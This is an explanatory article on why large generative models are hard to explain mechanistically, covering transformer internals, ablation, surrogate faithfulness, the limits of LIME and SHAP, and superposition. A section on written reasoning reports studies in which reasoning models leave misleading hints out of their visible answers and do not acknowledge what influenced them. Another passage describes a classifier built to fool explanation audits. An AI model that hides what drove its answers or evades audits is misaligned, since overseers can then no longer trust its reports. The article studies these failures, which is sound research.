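# Why large generative models are hard to explain mechanistically, and when simplifying them distorts what they do

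## What does it mean to explain a generative model mechanistically?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes which intermediate quantities the network computes from its input and how these combine to produce its output. Research that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a study as mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims by intervening on them. These internals are the parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and then kept fixed, and the activations, which are numbers the network computes anew for each input.

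A generative model learns from examples to produce new material of the same kind. A language model does this for text, which it handles as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a sequence, it outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out.

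Most image generators work by diffusion. Training adds a little random noise to each image repeatedly until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo this one small step at a time. The network can then start from fresh noise and produce a new image. If it also receives a caption at every step, the caption steers the result, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Early diffusion models used convolutional networks to remove the noise, but *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes that newer ones such as SD3 and FLUX.1 use transformers, the architecture behind language models. Most mechanistic research also studies transformers, usually in language models.

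### One token's way through a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this example to introduce their method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and this section uses it too. The position to follow is that of the last token, "is", where the model computes its prediction for the next word.

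The model first looks up "is" in a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. This vector, called the token's embedding, has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this way of describing transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later work follows it.

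At this stage the vector at "is" contains no information about Dallas. Elhage and colleagues considered a model that stops here and turns the embedding straight into a prediction. At best, it can reproduce how often each word follows "is" in general. To predict "Austin", a model has to move information from the earlier words to the position of "is".

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at "is" by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vector at every position so far by another matrix to get a "key" for each. It scores each key against the query with a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average another set of vectors,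 the "values", one for each position. It multiplies that average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". If "Dallas" got a large weight, the stream at "is" now contains some information about Dallas.

Next, an MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list with one entry per neuron, typically four times as many entries as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, which in the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero. Finally, it multiplies the list by a second matrix to return it to the stream's length and adds the result to the stream.

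This pair of layers repeats many times over, 96 times in GPT-3. Leaving aside some rescaling between the layers, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ added. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest one.

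The sum lets researchers ask how much each part contributed to the score for "Austin". But it simplifies the model less than it seems to, because what layer 40 adds depends on everything that layers 1 to 39 added.

### What researchers can read off, and what they cannot

Anyone who has the weights can carry out every step above and record every number. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. Nobody wrote the rules encoded in the weights. Training starts with random weights, and over trillions of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts them to make the correct next word a little more likely. Elhage and colleagues compare explaining the resulting model to recovering source code from a compiled program, which a machine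 can run but a person can hardly read.

To complete the Dallas sentence, the model might use a stored association between "capital", "Dallas" and "Austin", perhaps learned from similar sentences in its training data. Or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The architecture allows either, and the same layers could do both at once. The weights determine which happens, but we can't tell just by looking at a few billion weights.

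### Three ways to explain "Austin"

A behavioural explanation describes how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. A researcher could replace Dallas with fifty other cities and count how often the model names the correct capital. This takes little effort and covers many inputs, and if all fifty answers are right, the fifty-first probably will be too. But it treats the model as a black box. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour can use very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

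An attributive explanation scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. Here, "capital" and "Dallas" would probably score high and "Fact" low. Such scores can show, for example, that a model relied on a word it should have ignored. But a stored association and a two-step inference would both depend on "capital" and "Dallas", so we cannot tell from the scores which one the model used.

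A mechanistic explanation describes the internal steps that produced the word, usually in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that the model represents internally. Researchers assume that features are often represented as directions in activation space, the space of all possible activation values. The more strongly the activations point along the "Texas" direction, for example, the more strongly the "Texas" feature is present. Single neurons would be more convenient units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this at least partly to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

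Features and the components that compute them combine into circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found a chain in which features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", and these, together with features for "capital", promote "Austin". They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside it. Their evidence suggests that the model performs both computations.

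Researchers can test whether such an explanation is more than plausible by intervening on the model. In the basic form, ablation, they remove a component or replace its activation, run the rest of the model as usual, and see what changes. Barez and colleagues define the effect as some measure of the output in the normal run minus its value in the altered run. The measure could be, for instance, how far the logit for "Austin" exceeds that of a rival word. The replacement activation can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value from a run on a different input, which is usually called activation patching. The choice matters because the component may never be zero in normal use, in which case part of the effect comes from giving later layers unusual input.

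Ablation can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The circuit is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from an altered input. The result is harder to interpret when removing a component changes nothing, because researchers have seen other components take over the function of one they had switched off, an effect Quanta Magazine reports as emergent self-repair.

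Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the features for saying a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. They also suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with a parallel sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not by itself produce that answer, so the test is good evidence for a real intermediate step. But it covers only one sentence, on which the method worked well. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from the successes.

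### The same output from a different mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas step in a second model, which they built by using sparser, more readable parts called transcoders to imitate Haiku's MLP layers. They traced the steps there and then tested their findings on Haiku itself. Such a model is called a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that researchers study in place of the original in order to explain it. Researchers have to judge how well a surrogate matches the original, and outputs are the easiest thing to compare.

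A crude measure of output match is how often the two models rank the same token first. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. For each token, take the logarithm of the original's probability divided by the surrogate's. Then average these logarithms over all tokens, weighting each by the original's probability:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

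$P$ is the original's distribution and $Q$ the surrogate's. The result is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the original gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 and "Houston" 0.1, while a surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. A better surrogate with 0.85 and 0.15 scores about 0.011. Both put "Austin" first, so the crude measure would call them equally good. (The order of the two models matters: with the first surrogate's distribution as $P$ and the original's as $Q$, the figure is 0.311.)

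A divergence of zero means that the outputs match, but the steps that produce them can still differ. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives quicksort and mergesort as an example of different algorithms for the same function, sorting a list. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort splits it into (3, 1) and (4, 2), sorts each half to get (1, 3) and (2, 4), and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks one number, say the 3, puts the smaller numbers (1, 2) before it and the larger one (4) after it, and then sorts each side in the same way. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, but quicksort never forms the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4).

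Someone who explained a mergesort program as if it were quicksort would predict every output correctly but get the steps wrong. The mistake would become apparent if the program broke. Suppose a fault makes mergesort join the sorted halves 1, 3 and 2, 4 end to end without comparing them. It would return 1, 3, 2, 4. Quicksort already joins its pieces end to end, so the same fault wouldn't change its output.

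The problem is worse for learned models, because nobody can compare their outputs on every possible input. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks sameness of output as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms agree with a given one on any finite set of inputs. For a sorting algorithm, one of these is a table that lists the right answer for each test case. It passes the test but has no method of sorting, so it fails on any list it doesn't contain. Researchers call inputs out of distribution when they differ systematically from those used to train the model or fit the surrogate. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, Olah (2025) is particularly concerned that surrogates that compute differently from the model may also generalise differently to such inputs, but asks readers to hold the note's claims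 with low confidence.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a surrogate computes its output by the same intermediate steps as the original. A surrogate that must match the original's activations after every layer has less room to compute differently than one that must match only the final output, but even exact matches don't guarantee the same mechanism. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) add corrections to their surrogate so that its activations and outputs match the original's exactly on one chosen prompt, and they warn that the mechanisms may still differ. They test for this by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the responses.

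A surrogate that contained only a stored link from "capital" and "Dallas" to "Austin" could reproduce Haiku's probabilities on the Dallas sentence with zero divergence. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Haiku changes the answer to "Sacramento", but the same replacement can't be made in the surrogate because it contains no representation of "Texas".

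## Why do the usual explanation methods fit generative models badly?

The best-known methods for explaining a model's predictions are LIME and SHAP. Both produce attributive explanations. Researchers designed them for models that turn an input into a single number or choose from a short list of labels. The methods need no access to weights or activations, only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs. This makes them easy to apply to almost any model, including a language model, but generated text breaks several of their assumptions. (Papers on these methods call the parts of an input "features". These are not the internal features that mechanistic research looks for, so "inputs" is the safer word here.)

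### LIME fits a linear model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the score that a classifier gave a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the words that are present. Copies closer to the original count for more, so the fit minimises

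$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the linear model, $z$ is a perturbed copy of the original text $x$, and $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close $z$ is to $x$. The non-zero word weights in $g$ are the explanation, and limiting their number keeps it readable.

LIME can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

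But a linear model only adds up contributions, so it can't represent a word that changes the effect of another word. Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives these scores, and that all four cases count equally in the fit:

| Words present | Classifier's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1 | −0.5 |

The weight of "good" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it, or (1 − 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0. The weight of "not" is (0 − 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = −1. Adding "good" always changes the score, by +1 if "not" is absent and by −1 if it is present. These two effects cancel out in the average, so anyone reading the weights would conclude that "good" is irrelevant.

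Giving more weight to copies closer to the original changes the scores, but nothing about the classifier determines which weighting to use. If each deleted word halves a copy's weight, "good" scores −1/3 and "not" scores −4/3. If the copy with neither word gets zero weight, they score −1 and −2, which are the effects of each word when the other is present.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the perturbed copies of the input and showing users the result. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports such measurements for networks of increasing complexity on five datasets, and the linear version's fit fell sharply as the networks grew. The paper promotes a rival version of LIME, and its networks were tiny next to a language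 model, but the trend suggests that linear explanations may fit larger models poorly.

### SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that LIME's weighting is arbitrary and derived an alternative from game theory. Their method, SHAP, starts from the prediction one would expect without knowing any of the inputs. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected prediction. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

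$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division with these three properties: the attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

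For "not good", let $v$ be the classifier's score with the unknown words deleted. Adding "good" first raises the score by 1, and then adding "not" lowers it by 2. In the other order, "not" leaves the score unchanged and "good" lowers it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, "good" gets 0 and "not" gets −1, the same as in the equally weighted fit. All three properties hold, but none of them guarantees that an input with zero attribution has no effect.

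### A global surrogate copies the model's behaviour everywhere

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, whereas a global surrogate is a single readable model that imitates the original on all inputs. Researchers train it on the original's outputs instead of the correct answers. For example, a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can reproduce the sentiment scores exactly. The score is 0 if "good" is absent, −1 if "good" appears with "not", and 1 if "good" appears without "not".

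Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built such decision trees one question at a time. At each possible branching point, their program generated new inputs that would reach it, ran the original model on them, and chose the question that best separated the outputs. They used an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure fidelity, meaning how well the tree's outputs matched the original model's. On new examples, the trees scored 0.957 against one model of breast cancer data and 0.842 against a neural network for prostate cancer data.

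They argue that a tree "mirrors the computation" of the original if the approximation is good. This doesn't follow, for the same reason that a description of quicksort doesn't explain a mergesort program. In their own stability test, they extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same split at the same point. The average was 52% with 2,000 generated inputs per split and 67% with 20,000. Some of the mismatches may be small differences in a threshold, but trees with different splits can't all show the original's steps.

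How well a surrogate matches the original model's outputs depends on the measure used and the cases tested. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, used one linear model per code to imitate a neural network that assigns 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital records. The surrogate was very good at ranking which records the network would give a code, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1, but its average F1 score for the yes-or-no decisions was only 0.052, probably in part because its outputs weren't proper probabilities. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that a global surrogate can also match the original less well for some groups of people than for others, with accuracy gaps of up to 13.5%.

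A surrogate for a language model would have to predict the next token after any possible text, and no decision tree small enough to read could do that. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) gives the usual reason for using local surrogates instead, which is that a simple model can match a complicated one more closely over a small region.

### What generated text adds

LIME and SHAP need a number to explain. A classifier with ten labels produces ten numbers, one per label. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, so the researcher has to choose what to measure. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes how Captum, a software library of attribution methods, lets users pick a target text and see how parts of the prompt affect how likely the model is to produce it.

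Choosing a target creates a new problem, because many texts may be acceptable. Asked to complete the sentence about Dallas, a model could write "Austin", "Austin, Texas" or "the city of Austin". If deleting "Fact" from the prompt makes the model switch from one wording to another, the probability of the target drops and "Fact" looks important, although the answer hasn't changed. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) investigates several functions that turn output text into a number, including some that need only the text itself. Such a function might measure how similar two answers are in meaning, but the attributions then depend on another judgement, about what counts as similar.

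A generative model's earlier outputs also become inputs to its later ones. Suppose a prompt mentions "Dallas" and the target output is "Austin, Texas". Once the model has written "Austin", that word alone makes "Texas" likely. A method that holds the target fixed keeps "Austin" in place even after deleting "Dallas" from the prompt, so "Dallas" seems to matter little for "Texas". If the model had generated its own text from the altered prompt, it might have named another city and state. Fixing the target therefore hides how the prompt affects later words through earlier ones, but letting the text vary makes it hard to tell which words in the two outputs correspond.

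Perturbing a prompt can also make it ungrammatical. Deleting "Dallas" leaves "Fact: the capital of the state containing is". Few sentences in the training data look like that, so the model's response partly reflects how it handles broken text. In principle, SHAP averages over plausible replacements for the missing words, but Lundberg and Lee's practical approximation treats inputs as independent, which could produce "the capital of the state containing yesterday".

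Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that explanations can be badly wrong when perturbed inputs differ from real ones. They built a classifier that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend from race alone. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the perturbed copies that LIME generates, which was easy because the added noise made the copies unlike real defendants' records. The combined system used race for real defendants and an irrelevant, made-up input for the copies. LIME ranked the made-up input as most important for every defendant in the test set, although every real decision still depended on race. A version built to fool SHAP succeeded for 84% of defendants, but it matched only 91% of the race-based classifier's decisions.

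These attacks are several years old and targeted standard versions of both methods. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at a defence. The underlying weakness matters for language models even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone, because a model can easily respond differently to broken prompts than to ordinary ones.

### What attributions cannot tell us, even in principle

The zero for "good" might look like an unlucky example. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attribution methods can fail to reveal how a model responds to small changes in an input. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline set of inputs $\mu$:

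$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Linearity requires that when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorems do not cover LIME.

A loan model with a single input, income, shows why completeness is a problem. Completeness requires the attribution to income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If those scores are 0.7 and 0.5, the attribution is 0.2. The applicant can't learn from this whether earning slightly more would raise the score, because the score near this income could be rising, falling or flat, as long as scores at other incomes keep the average at 0.5.

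The proof extends this idea to many inputs. For any behaviour near the example and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They can therefore give the same attribution to a model whose output rises with the input and to one whose output falls. Suppose that a user has to decide between these two possibilities from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the chance of correctly recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the chance of correctly recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

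$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 for each and so does just as well.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the example and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the constructed ones, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two possible values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the "not good" example.

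Trained networks might behave more regularly than the worst case, enough for attributions to be informative. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to an input at all, and if raising that input would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope at the input could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance.

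They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For "not good", this means looking at all four scores, which show that "good" matters. The same approach works for a language model when the question is narrow enough, but it gives a behavioural explanation.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can then rely on different inputs, which Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe as the Rashomon effect in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next, so it can't be stable. Since the conflict is between models, the result mainly limits explanations that should survive retraining. It leaves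 open whether a ranking could be faithful to one fixed model.

### Does a faithful explanation have to equal the model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with another. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it disagrees with the original in 10% of cases, a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it. She would rather use interpretable models from the start, and says that they need not be less accurate.

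Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They asked only that an explanation be faithful near one input.

Rudin's argument counts against a simpler model offered as a full replacement for the original. It doesn't rule out partial explanations, which can leave things out without being wrong. For example, the claim that Haiku's answer to the Dallas sentence depends partly on an internal representation of Texas can be true even though it omits almost everything the model does.

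Rudin has since co-authored a definition under which a partial explanation can be faithful. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) consider a lender whose model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. They count "your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger" as a faithful explanation, because the model does reject everyone who fits that description. The explanation also needn't mention other reasons for the rejection. This is a weak sense of faithfulness, because the applicant may wrongly conclude that age played a part. Zhong, Chen and Rudin can also guarantee it only because their model consists of readable rules. Researchers have no such rules for a language model, so they still need a way to check whether a partial explanation is true.

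Zhong and colleagues used the same credit models to test LIME. They treated its explanations as rejection rules and measured how often these rules covered applicants whom the model had not rejected. The false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on three credit datasets, compared with zero for their own method. This is a demanding test for LIME, which is designed to be accurate only near one applicant and doesn't normally produce rules for others. The figures come from small models of credit data, so we can't infer from them how often LIME would be wrong about a language model.

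Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply to Rudin that users can measure whether a surrogate is faithful enough for a given use. For example, before explaining an important prediction, a user can check that the surrogate and the original agree on it. This partly answers the worry about the unknown 10%, but the surrogate and the original may still agree for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a surrogate could match the predictions fairly well by using race, which the original never uses. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. To find out which inputs the original uses, and how, researchers have to test the original.

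### Written reasoning as an explanation

Unlike a classifier, a language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. It then reads this text back as input, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but the text may omit other things that affected it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints and analysed 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The concern is that models acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but omit it from the answer that users see. In some cases, the model may have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, and so had less to disclose. It is harder to judge whether the reasoning itself is complete. Mentioning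 a hint doesn't show that the answer depended on it, so *Lie to Me* (2026) used three other models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged that dependence, but they saw at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a known influence into the model's reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein and a reason for doing so, then compared it with the model's own account of its answer. It found that the inserted text can change the answer without the model acknowledging its influence.

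## What makes the inside of a large model hard to describe?

Researchers study a model's activations because scores for the parts of a prompt don't show how the model computed its answer, and the model's written reasoning may leave things out. The neurons in an MLP layer are the obvious units to start with, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. If every neuron responded to one recognisable property, a researcher could label each one and use the labels to describe the computation.

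### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons detect a single property of text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2023) searched language models for such neurons and found some that detect French. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

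Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour associated with each concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons responding to a single concept seem to be rare in large language models, although Barez and colleagues cite newer findings that MLP neurons are easier to interpret.

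A neuron's meaning can also seem clearer than it is. Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) also did this for random directions in activation space and, according to Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which fits extra features into a layer by letting their directions partly overlap.

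Suppose that a layer has two neurons and there are three features to represent, each either absent (0) or present (1). Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so let the three directions point 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The activation $h$ is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. A threshold then replaces negative results with zero.

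| Features present | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, and the threshold removes both. When two are present, each reads as half its true value. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish this case from an empty input. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second responds to two of them in opposite directions.

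This arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, and the expected squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.00015. A layer that gave two features a neuron each and always read the third as absent would have an expected error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. But if each feature is present half the time, overlapping directions do slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.5. Since training reduces error, it should favour overlap when features are rare.

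In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues found this pattern by training small networks to compress 20 artificial features of varying importance into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks represented the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, which networks without the threshold never did.

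Most properties of text are probably rare in this sense, because any one passage expresses only a small fraction of the concepts a language model might represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) assumes this and proves that the number of features a layer can store and read back can grow exponentially with its width. The number of features present at once matters more. Shi and colleagues report that the width must grow almost with the square of this number if a single linear map has to read back every possible combination.

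### Is superposition established in large models?

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks but wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Much of the later evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used this method to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than its activations have dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls such results direct evidence of superposition.

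The number of entries in a dictionary does not establish how many features a model has, because researchers choose the dictionary's size and several entries may describe the same feature. Shi and colleagues note that even the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of these dictionaries, say that 30 million entries would not establish that there are 30 million features. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and they describe superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

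Another line of evidence is how prediction error, or loss, falls as models get wider. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued from a toy model that with strong superposition, loss should be inversely proportional to width. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 in open-weight language models, close to the predicted 1. But Liu and colleagues counted each token as a feature and examined only the final step, which turns activations into token scores, so the result doesn't show whether the middle layers use superposition.

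Polysemantic neurons are also inconclusive, because they can have other causes. Two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that random starting weights can also lead several features to share a neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues found no measurements of how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

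The cause affects what researchers should do next. If features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, researchers only need to find the features' axes, which can't outnumber the dimensions. If there is superposition, they have to find an unknown number of overlapping directions.

### Computing with shared neurons

A layer also computes new features from the ones it receives, but it is less clear whether trained networks share neurons to do this. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a toy network with 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained to apply the same simple nonlinear function to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the task also mixed the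 inputs together slightly, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and dropped the others. With the error raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them imperfectly. Each input used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's pattern of activation onto the neurons of another, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computed with shared neurons. In such a network, even a complete description of one neuron would reveal little about how the network handles any one input.

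Superposition can also make the connections between features misleading. In the three-feature example, a neuron in the next layer that detects the first feature would have weights that point along $w_1$. Those weights would also link it to the second and third features with a strength of −0.5, even if these links don't help the computation. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted links interference weights.

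On a single prompt, a researcher can ignore links from features that are absent. A general account of the model has to cover every prompt, so researchers need a way to separate real links from interference. Strength alone may not distinguish them, since Shi and colleagues report that real links and interference overlapped in strength for one feature in a one-layer language model. Olah and colleagues consider this problem a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole model, although they present their note as informal and preliminary.

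### Features that are not single directions

Superposition, as described so far, assumes that each feature is one direction, with one number for its strength, but some features may not fit this description. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle, about 51° apart. It could then get from Saturday to the day two days later, Monday, by turning about 103°, without a special rule for the end of the week. A straight line starting on Monday would put Sunday at the opposite end, even though the two days are adjacent. The circle needs two dimensions, and neither is a feature on its own.

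Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found days, months and years arranged in circles in language models. To test whether the models used these circles, Engels and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that lay in the plane of the circle. This changed the answers on two sets of questions with fixed wording, so the information in the plane affects what the model does. But the result doesn't show that the circle is the basic unit, because several correlated one-dimensional features might also form a circle when a layer compresses them.

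A sparse autoencoder returns a list of single directions, whatever the feature's shape. In a counting task that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied, the model represented the count along a curve, and the dictionary of directions split that curve into separate entries. Someone reading the entries could label each one correctly but miss that they belong together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is already committed to the theory that features are linear and rarely active.

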